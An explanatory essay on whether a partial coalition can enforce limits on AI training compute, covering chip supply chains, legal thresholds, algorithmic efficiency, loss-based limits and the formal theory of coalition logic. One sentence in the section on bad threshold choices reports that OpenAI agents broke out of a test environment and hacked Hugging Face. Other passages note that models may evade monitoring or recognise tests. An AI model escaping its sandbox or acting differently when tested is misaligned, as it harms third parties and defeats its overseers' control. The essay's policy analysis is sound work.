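# Whether some AI companies or states can enforce limits on training compute without the rest

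## What it means for some to enforce a compute limit on all

A compute limit is a rule that no training run for an AI model may use more than a stated amount of computation. Some researchers want governments to adopt one soon, to slow or halt the building of AI systems that people could not control. Others would keep it in reserve. Either way, the limit faces a collective action problem, because companies and states compete to build advanced AI and a limit that binds only the cautious ones lets the others get ahead. The question is therefore whether a coalition, meaning any set of states, companies or regulators that act together, can enforce the limit on non-members too.

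### Training compute

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

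A single chip would take far too long to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that is the usual standard of comparison, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need almost 8,000 years, and about 32,000 of them would need three months. The chips also need fast links between them because they all work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them in one place.

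Developers pay for more training compute because it improves their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which a model's prediction errors fall as compute, data and model size grow together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months and had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. The compute a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

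Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Proposals aim at training because once a dangerous model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on equipment too small for an inspector to find.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI bases this conversion on each chip's highest rate of 8-bit operations, and warns that the result does not perfectly match performance on real work. By this measure, suppliers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of them were running.

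### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues made the argument for governing AI through hardware in the form policymakers now know. They compare compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find four differences.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms are harder to control. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, and a published AI technique is no easier to recall. Very few companies can make the chips. Chips can also be counted and their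 speed and memory measured, whereas there is no good unit for research talent.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes almost all the same points and warns that a developer can get round controls on the location of hardware by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a satellite photograph doesn't show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or what they are computing, so a regulator still needs reports from the owner. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, but a violator needs to hide only a small part of that. The case for compute is best read as a claim that chips are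 a better target than algorithms, which are a poor target.

### Who holds what

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that goes alongside the processor. The finished chips go mainly to a handful of cloud companies, which use some and rent out the rest.

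| Player | Main examples | What it could do to support a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers | ASML | Refuse machines to new chip factories |
| Chip and memory factories | TSMC; SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Refuse to produce for an outsider |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Choose customers; build monitoring into chips |
| Cloud owners | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Refuse to rent; report large training runs |
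| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Keep their own runs under the limit |
| Regulators | National agencies | License, inspect and fine within their territory |
| States | United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea | Ban exports, impose sanctions, use force |

Some companies have more than one role. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains frontier models, and Epoch AI estimates that it has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. The five cloud owners in the table held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for their compute, so they have less physical control over training than the cloud owners do. Because owning compute differs from using it, Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of use, described in *Introducing the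 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

These actors differ as much in how soon their limits take effect as in size. A cloud owner can cut off a customer the same day, but only from its own machines. ASML and TSMC can restrict the supply of nearly all future advanced chips, but they can't control the millions already sold.

### The dispute

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that a compute limit can work without everyone's consent. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by members of the team, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some people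 objected that other countries would stay out and keep training above the limit.

The team writes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud. Outsiders then cannot buy new chips, buy the machines to make them, or rent the coalition's chips. The chips they already own wear out and become obsolete. If an outsider keeps training above the limit anyway, the coalition moves from sanctions to cyber operations and, at the extreme, to seizing or disabling the hardware.

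The "partial" coalition includes the United States, China and the countries that hold the chip supply chain, so it has nearly all the hardware despite including only some states. It relies on coercion as well as denial. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", which a partial coalition can achieve only if the limit can cover countries that have not signed it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would probably fail in a couple of years as the next-closest developer caught up.

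The objection still holds in a narrower form: one non-member with enough chips can undo the limit, however large the coalition. The absolute number of chips outside the coalition therefore matters more than the share inside it. Suppose a coalition held 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the owners of the remaining 200,000 could link them up, they could carry out six training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting three months. Similarly, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI compute at nine times China's, but China's compute may still be enough to train models above the limit.

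Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett collects estimates that they cut it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years; at the high end, in about 14 months. The MIRI team accepts that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a compute-poor state many years.

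A coalition that can enforce a compute limit this year might not be able to enforce an equally protective one in three years, because the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent gain to algorithms, while calling compute an important basis for AI research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" models need not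 include the largest ones, which may well have used more. His correction is fair, but it doesn't change the trend.

### Forcing, blocking and being willing

Arguments about partial coalitions often conflate three things that are easier to distinguish in a simple example. Suppose ten households share a private road with a gate at the end. Some of them want the gate shut all night, and six of the ten have keys.

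A group can force an outcome if its members have a joint course of action that secures it whatever everyone else does. Coalition logic, a branch of logic about what groups can bring about, makes this definition exact. For example, if six people each hold a key to a gate, only all six together can force it to stay shut, because anyone left out could unlock it.

A group can block an outcome if it can force the opposite. Here, any household with a key can block the gate from staying shut by opening it, but it can't keep the gate shut on its own. Households without keys can do neither.

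A group of companies or states might be able to enforce a compute limit and still not do so. Similarly, six people who hold the keys to a gate could all agree to keep it locked and still leave it open because one of them expects a late delivery.

Any company or state with a cluster large enough to exceed a compute limit can keep the limit from holding by exceeding it, but cannot force others to comply. ASML and TSMC can refuse to supply new chipmaking machines and chips. Such a refusal would matter more each year as old chips wear out, but existing clusters could still exceed the limit.

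The example also shows that the power to force or block an outcome depends on which moves are available to the players. A lone keyholder can't block the neighbours if they may change the lock. The MIRI team's sanctions, sabotage and seizures amount to changing the lock, so anyone who doubts that states would use them, or could do so in time, also has reason to doubt that the coalition can force the limit.

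Willingness may be the scarcest of the three. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They said the world lacks the tools for a deliberate slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Cloud owners could already refuse large training runs to many of their customers, but they earn their money by renting computing power to those customers.

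### The order of the judgement

Whether a particular coalition could enforce a limit depends on a series of questions, each of which can be answered only after the one before it.

1. State the outcome: how many FLOP, for how long, and what counts as a breach.
2. List the players and their possible moves, and use coalition logic to work out which groups can force that outcome and which can only block it. A small model with a few players helps to expose mistakes.
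3. Measure how much computing power would stay outside the coalition, in H100-equivalents as well as in percentages.
4. Compare the coalition's plan to deny chips to outsiders with what export controls have achieved so far.
5. Ask how members would check on one another, and how large a hidden run could escape them.
6. Work out what each member gains by staying or leaving, and how earlier agreements dealt with countries that never joined.
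7. Apply the results to actual proposals, first the pledges among AI companies and then the coalitions of states.

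## Choosing the outcome to be enforced

Whether a coalition can enforce a compute limit depends on what counts as success. A group of companies that promises to stay under 10^26 FLOP has a much smaller task than a group of states that promises nobody will exceed it, though both may call their promise a limit. Most proposals aim at one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What has to be true | What the coalition needs |
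|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Members keep their own runs under the limit | Control over its own members |
| Delay | Non-members cross the limit at least a stated time later than they otherwise would | Leverage over chips, chipmaking machines or cloud access |
| Detection | The coalition learns of every run above the limit, wherever it happens | Sight of every place that could hold enough chips |
| Universal limit | No run anywhere exceeds the limit | The ability to prevent or stop every such run |

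The table lists the outcomes roughly from easiest to hardest. Any coalition can enforce restraint, because restraint depends only on what its members do, although a member state still has to control the companies on its territory. Restraint may not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months.

Tighter export rules might delay an outsider by a few months, while a ten-year delay would require control of nearly the whole supply chain. Imposing a short delay is therefore easier than catching every hidden training run, but imposing a long one may be harder.

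A universal limit implies the other three outcomes. If no run anywhere exceeds the limit, then no member's run does, outsiders stay below it for as long as it lasts, and there are no breaches for the coalition to miss. None of the other outcomes implies a universal limit by itself, but restraint by members combined with a delay that keeps every outsider below the limit until 2036 amounts to a universal limit until then. Detection also leads to one if the coalition can stop a run before it finishes, which means finding a three-month run within weeks.

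Coalition logic treats each outcome as a set of possible end states. One outcome implies another when every end state in the first is also in the second, so showing that a coalition cannot force the second also shows that it cannot force the first. For example, suppose some outsider is ready to cross the limit today. If a coalition cannot hold that outsider back for two years, it cannot force a two-year universal limit either.

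### The thresholds in force and on paper

The laws now in force use a compute threshold to decide which developers must disclose information, and none of them aims at any of these outcomes.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in early December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 | Presumption of "systemic risk"; testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
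| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus registration for large developers and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A disclosure statement; framework and audits from 2028 |
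| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 and 10^24 | Proposal only | Approval and monitoring above 10^22; prohibition above 10^24 |

The state laws set a compute threshold ten times higher than the European one, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A KPMG comparison finds that all three laws share a core duty for large developers to write, publish and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In New York, "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Smaller developers of models above the threshold must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates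 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois comes closest to licensing. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes a clause that bars developers from building or running a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The heavier duties take effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But a developer that files the statement and pays the fee can train a model of any size. California's law doesn't limit compute either. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy.

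Only the MIRI draft would forbid a training run. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by their figures, would already exceed the limit.

A low compute limit is harder for the coalition to enforce. A three-month training run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 320 H100s, so the owners of 200,000 H100-equivalents could carry out more than 600 such runs at once, compared with six runs of 10^26 FLOP.

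### Compute as a stand-in for capability

People who want a compute limit are worried about what models can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping their developer's control. They limit compute because it is easier to observe than capabilities. A developer knows the size of a run before starting it, but finds out what the model can do only by training and testing it. An inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, without access to the model.

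A compute limit works only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same ability. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that it no longer does. As backslashN noted, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes compute used for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

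Most of those Claude models therefore fall outside the three states' definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The laws still cover Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold. If a coalition had imposed a universal limit of 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, Anthropic could still have released most of its models, provided it hadn't used a larger model to train them.

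### How fast a fixed limit loses its force

The best-known recent estimate of the drift comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

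Here k is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

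At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today takes about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed falls below the EU's threshold in about 15 months and below MIRI's prohibition threshold in about 31. After two years, a developer still limited to 10^26 FLOP could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today.

By the same estimates, frontier capability has grown by about 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year. This suggests that a limit fixed at the scale of today's largest training runs would slow progress by a little under half, if algorithms kept improving as before.

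The factor of six is a soft number, and the answer moves a good deal with it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis in Ho and colleagues | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | Average of three Llama generations | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | Models with the best algorithms of their time | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
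| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |

Ho and colleagues report an even wider full range, from no fall to a 50-fold fall. Most of the spread comes from k, which they estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 3.1 models have a low k, which means compute explains less of the progress and algorithms must explain more, so the resulting rate is high. Ho and colleagues distrust that estimate but found no strong reason to drop it.

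An older paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), gives a much slower rate. It found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Recent progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's capability index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024.

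Efficiency may also improve more slowly under a low limit. Many new techniques help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, and assumed one rate of improvement for training runs of all sizes. If Davidson is right, some of the gains behind the sixfold figure would be useless to a developer held to 10^24 FLOP. That favours a low threshold, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

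### Limits that fall over time

To keep capability constant, a coalition would have to lower the compute limit as fast as training efficiency improves. A limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls sixfold a year would reach 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A run of that size needs about 900 H100s for three months, compared with 32,000 for a run at the original limit, so the coalition would have to watch many more data centres and deny chips to many more buyers. It would also ban work that was legal the year before, and members who had invested in that work would object.

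A schedule fixed in advance would spare the members a fight over each reduction. But if they planned for sixfold gains each year and the true rate were ninefold, the capability allowed under the limit would gradually rise. If the true rate were threefold, the limit would fall sixfold each year when a threefold cut would be enough.

Members could instead revise the limit when the evidence changes. The scale built by Ho and colleagues might help them notice such a change, since in simulations it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38% of the trials in which nothing had changed, so a coalition could not sensibly adjust the limit automatically whenever the scale indicated a change.

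The MIRI draft starts with low thresholds, lets the parties change them, and bans research into better algorithms, which cause the drift. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a California bill, SB 27, introduced on December 7, 2026, that also has adjustable limits. The bill would limit compute for AI research and could limit capability itself, and the government would decide how the limits change.

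### Measuring capability instead

If compute is a poor guide to capability, a coalition might do better to limit capability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something close to this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for a shared measure based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better, and developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" and not cross each one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

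Loss has a clear advantage over FLOP because it falls when algorithms improve as well as when compute grows. It can also fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

The main weakness of a limit on loss is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. Anthropic's figures, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much that can be. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, the less capable model. Anthropic also warns that a limit on loss would push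 developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Comparing companies is even harder. Models read text in chunks called tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts both criticisms but still finds the measure highly useful. That seems right for tracking one company's progress over time, but too generous if the measure is used to set binding limits on rival companies.

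Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But tests become less useful over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, published by the evaluation group METR in November 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of being tested, which makes a low score harder to trust.

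A more basic problem for a partial coalition is that testing a model requires access to it, which a non-member has no reason to grant. The coalition could also run its tests only after the model existed. Members could use a capability limit to restrain themselves, but to delay outsiders or detect their training runs, they would have to rely on what they can observe or withhold, namely chips. The sensible approach is to use capability tests on members' models to set the compute threshold, and to enforce that threshold.

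### Signs of a bad choice

If every developer complies without having to change its plans, the limit is probably too high. A limit that is too low catches ordinary commercial work that nobody considers dangerous, so developers constantly request exemptions.

A rule can also miss the events that led people to want it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The problem was the law's definition of an incident rather than its FLOP number, but a compute limit can similarly miss a dangerous model if the model is small.

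Developers may also move their effort to whatever the rule leaves out. For example, they may use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's training run may use little compute, even though the model benefits from the compute spent on the larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason. A coalition that counts only the final run would encourage developers to use distillation more.

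Aiming for delay also carries the risk that nobody can check whether the coalition succeeded, because nobody can observe when an outsider would have crossed the limit if the coalition had done nothing. A coalition that promises "a two-year delay" can therefore always claim to have delivered it. Others could detect a failure if the coalition instead promised that no non-member would complete a run above 10^25 FLOP before January 2029.

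## How coalition logic defines what a group can force

A promise such as "no training run above 10^25 FLOP before January 2029" is kept in some possible futures and broken in others. Coalition logic makes it a yes-or-no question whether a coalition can rule out every future in which the promise is broken. The answer depends on what its members can do and what everyone else can do.

### Players, moves and outcomes

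The theory starts from a game form, which consists of a set of players, the moves open to each player, and a rule that assigns one outcome to every combination of moves. A game form doesn't include the players' preferences over the outcomes. Keiding and Peleg (2002), in *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium*, add these to turn a game form into a game.

*Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, uses an example with two players, here called Anna and Ben. Each chooses between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert without knowing the other's choice.

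| | Ben goes to Bach | Ben goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to Bach | Both at Bach | Apart |
| Anna goes to Stravinsky | Apart | Both at Stravinsky |

Anna can't make sure that she and Ben meet at Bach, because Ben may go to Stravinsky. But by going to Bach she can make sure that they don't meet at Stravinsky, which limits the result to the set {both at Bach, apart}. The theory uses sets of outcomes because Anna can confine the result to a set even though she can't force any single outcome.

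An effectivity function, written E, is a table that gives every set of outcomes each coalition can force. For the concerts, the smallest such sets are these:

| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force |
|---|---|
| Nobody | {both at Bach, apart, both at Stravinsky} |
| Anna alone, or Ben alone | {both at Bach, apart} and {apart, both at Stravinsky} |
| Anna and Ben | {both at Bach}, {apart} and {both at Stravinsky} |

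Each coalition can also force any larger set that contains one of the sets in its row. The "nobody" row describes the empty coalition, which can force exactly what will happen whatever anyone does.

Forcing an outcome into a set is the same as ruling out every outcome outside it. Keiding and Peleg therefore suggest reading an effectivity function as a constitution, a list of what each group has the right to demand or refuse.

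### Who moves first

"Can force" has two possible meanings, depending on who has to commit first. Let a be a joint move of coalition C, b a joint move of everyone else, and o(a, b) the outcome.

- Alpha-effectivity: there is an a such that, for every b, o(a, b) is in X.
- Beta-effectivity: for every b, there is an a such that o(a, b) is in X.

Under alpha-effectivity, coalition C needs one plan that works whatever the others do. Under beta-effectivity, C may choose a different plan for each move the others make, as if it had seen their move first.

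The game of matching pennies shows the difference between alpha- and beta-effectiveness. Anna and Ben each put down a coin, heads or tails, and the coins either match or don't. Anna isn't alpha-effective for a match, because neither side guarantees one regardless of what Ben plays. She is beta-effective for a match, because whichever side Ben plays, she can play the same one. She is also beta-effective for a mismatch, and Ben is beta-effective for both outcomes.

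Keiding and Peleg collect the basic relations between alpha- and beta-effectivity. Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because a plan that works whatever the other players do is also a good reply to each thing they might do. For the coalition of all players the two are the same, since there are no outsiders. Most usefully, C fails to be alpha-effective for X exactly when the other players are beta-effective for not-X. To show that a coalition cannot force an outcome, it is therefore enough to show that the outsiders can prevent it under each of the coalition's plans. Their response can differ from plan to plan.

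A modeller can also build the order of play into the moves. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) describes a game form in which the second player acts after seeing the first player's choice, so each of the second player's moves is a complete rule for replying. If Ben sees Anna's coin, he has four such rules: always heads, always tails, copy her, or do the opposite. "Copy her" guarantees a match, so Ben is now alpha-effective for a match. Alpha-effectivity is enough for any order of play, provided the list of moves reflects who sees what before acting. A coalition that relies on beta-effectivity without checking who sees what is assuming it will see outsiders' moves in time to respond.

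Randomising narrows the gap between the two kinds of effectiveness in some games. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) defines both kinds by the average payoffs a coalition can secure for its members when players may randomise. In two-person games, the two kinds then coincide. If Anna tosses her coin and Ben must reply before seeing how it landed, their coins match half the time on average, whatever he does.

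With three players, the difference can return even when players randomise. In Aumann's example, two allies face an outsider, and each side has two moves. Unless the allies' move offsets the outsider's, one ally gains at the other's expense. If the allies know the outsider's odds, they can choose their own so that both break even on average, but they can't guarantee this if they must commit first.

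Aumann suspected that beta-effectiveness might be the more important notion, because it fits repeated games. Alpha-effectiveness is still the better test for a compute limit, because a single undetected breach may defeat the limit's purpose.

### From voting committees to a logic

The effectivity function comes from the study of voting. Moulin and Peleg introduced it in 1982 in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a committee. For each coalition, the function lists the sets of outcomes into which that coalition can force the decision. Moulin and Peleg were working on implementation, the problem of designing rules that lead self-interested people to produce the results a society wants.

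Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, took alpha-effectivity from this literature and proposed a formal language for reasoning about it. He gave the resulting system, Coalition Logic, a complete set of axioms in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). Its central formula is

[C]p

which means "coalition C can ensure p". Here p is any statement that is true in some states of the world and false in others. Each state w has its own game form, and so its own effectivity function E_w, because what people can do depends on the situation they are in. The truth condition is:

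[C]p is true at w exactly when the set of states where p is true belongs to E_w(C).

[C]p is itself true in some states and false in others, so one such formula can contain another. The formula [A][B]p means that A can bring about a state in which B can ensure p. For example, a parliament with no means of inspecting factories may still be able to create an inspectorate that can inspect them.

The statement p can also be about a quantity. *Value Coalition Logic* (2026) uses formulas of the form [C](x ∈ A), which mean that C can force the next value of the variable x into the range A. A limit on training compute has this form if x is the size of the largest training run and A is the range of numbers up to the limit.

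Pauly also showed that deciding whether a formula in this logic is true in at least one model is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the length of the formula. He traced the difficulty to players' freedom to combine their strategies. Checking a claim about one small model is much easier, because one can go through every combination of moves.

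### Five conditions on any table of powers

Some tables of powers describe impossible games. For example, if Anna could guarantee a match while Ben could guarantee a mismatch, the game would have no possible result. An effectivity function is playable if it meets five conditions, which Pauly also expressed as axioms of the logic. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Alechina, 2018) lists the conditions and axioms together.

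In the table, N is the set of all players, S the set of all outcomes and ∅ the empty set. X ∈ E(C) means C can force X. X ∩ Y is the set of outcomes in both X and Y, C ∪ D is the two coalitions combined, and S∖X is the set of outcomes outside X.

| Condition | In words | In symbols | As an axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | No coalition can force the impossible | ∅ ∉ E(C) | not [C](false) |
| Safety | Every coalition can force the result to be one of the possible outcomes | S ∈ E(C) | [C](true) |
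| Outcome monotonicity | A coalition that can force a narrow set can force any wider set around it | If X ∈ E(C) and X ⊆ Y, then Y ∈ E(C) | If [C](p and q), then [C]q |
| Superadditivity | Two coalitions with no member in common can combine what each can force | X ∩ Y ∈ E(C ∪ D) whenever X ∈ E(C), Y ∈ E(D) and C ∩ D = ∅ | If [C]p and [D]q, then [C ∪ D](p and q) |
| N-maximality | Unless not-X is inevitable, all players together can force X | If S∖X ∉ E(∅), then X ∈ E(N) | If not [∅](not p), then [N]p |

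Every game form satisfies all five conditions. Liveness and safety hold because each combination of moves leads to some outcome in S. Outcome monotonicity holds because a plan that keeps the result inside X also keeps it inside any set that contains X. N-maximality holds because, if not-X is not inevitable, at least one combination of moves leads to an outcome in X, and all players together can choose it.

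To see why superadditivity holds, suppose C has a plan that secures X whatever others do, and D has a plan that secures Y whatever others do. If both carry out their plans, each plan still works, so the outcome lies in both X and Y. In the concert example, Anna can secure {both at Bach, apart} and Ben can secure {apart, both at Stravinsky}, so together they can force "apart", the only outcome in both sets.

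Anna and Ben can also agree to meet at Bach, which doesn't follow from superadditivity. Goranko and colleagues note that a combined coalition may have more power than the separate abilities of its parts imply. Someone who lists only what each state or company can do alone will therefore miss some of what they could do together.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, derives two consequences that any judgement about coalitions relies on.

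A coalition that gains members can still force everything it could force before. Suppose C can force X, and D contains C. By safety, the extra members of D can force S. They share no member with C, so by superadditivity D can force X ∩ S, which is X.

If C can force X, the players outside C cannot force not-X. If they could, then by superadditivity all players together could force the overlap of X and not-X. That overlap is empty, and liveness rules out forcing an empty set of outcomes.

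Both proofs assume that a coalition can act as a single agent. Real alliances often decide by consensus, and adding a member with a veto can reduce what the alliance is able to do. To capture this, a modeller has to include the voting procedure in the game form.

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops three further assumptions of the standard theory: that every coalition always has a joint move, that separate coalitions can always carry out their moves together, and that everyone's moves together determine the outcome. The second assumption can fail when players draw on the same scarce resource. If one hotel room is left, either Anna or Ben can book it, but not both.

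### When a table of powers describes a possible game

Pauly's representation theorem states that an effectivity function is playable exactly when some game form produces it. If this is right, an analyst can list what each group can do, perhaps from treaties or company charters, and check the five conditions for playability to learn whether the list is consistent with some set of moves and rules.

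The proof builds such a game form directly:

1. Each player names a set of outcomes for every coalition the player could belong to, choosing only sets which that coalition can force. Each player also submits a number and a rule for picking one outcome from any set.
2. If all players named the same set for the group as a whole, they stay together. Otherwise the group splits into the largest subgroups that agree, and the splitting continues until the members of each subgroup agree on a set for their own subgroup.
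3. The outcome must lie in the chosen set of every subgroup. Superadditivity and liveness guarantee that at least one outcome does.
4. If several outcomes remain, the sum of the submitted numbers picks out one player, whose rule settles the matter.

The last step keeps coalitions from gaining extra power, because any outsider can change a number and become the player who makes the final choice.

Goranko and colleagues found that the theorem fails for some games with infinitely many outcomes. Their counterexample has one player and the natural numbers as outcomes. The player can force any infinite set of numbers but no finite one. The empty coalition can force any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. This effectivity function meets all five conditions.

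No game form can produce this counterexample, however. In a game form, the smallest set that the empty coalition can force is the set of outcomes that can actually occur. The counterexample has no smallest set, because removing one more number from any set the empty coalition can force still leaves out only finitely many. Each move by a sole player in a game form also selects one particular number, so the player can force that number, which is impossible in the counterexample.

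The original proof fails for the empty coalition. It shows that a coalition C can force X by having the members of C name X, but the empty coalition has no members.

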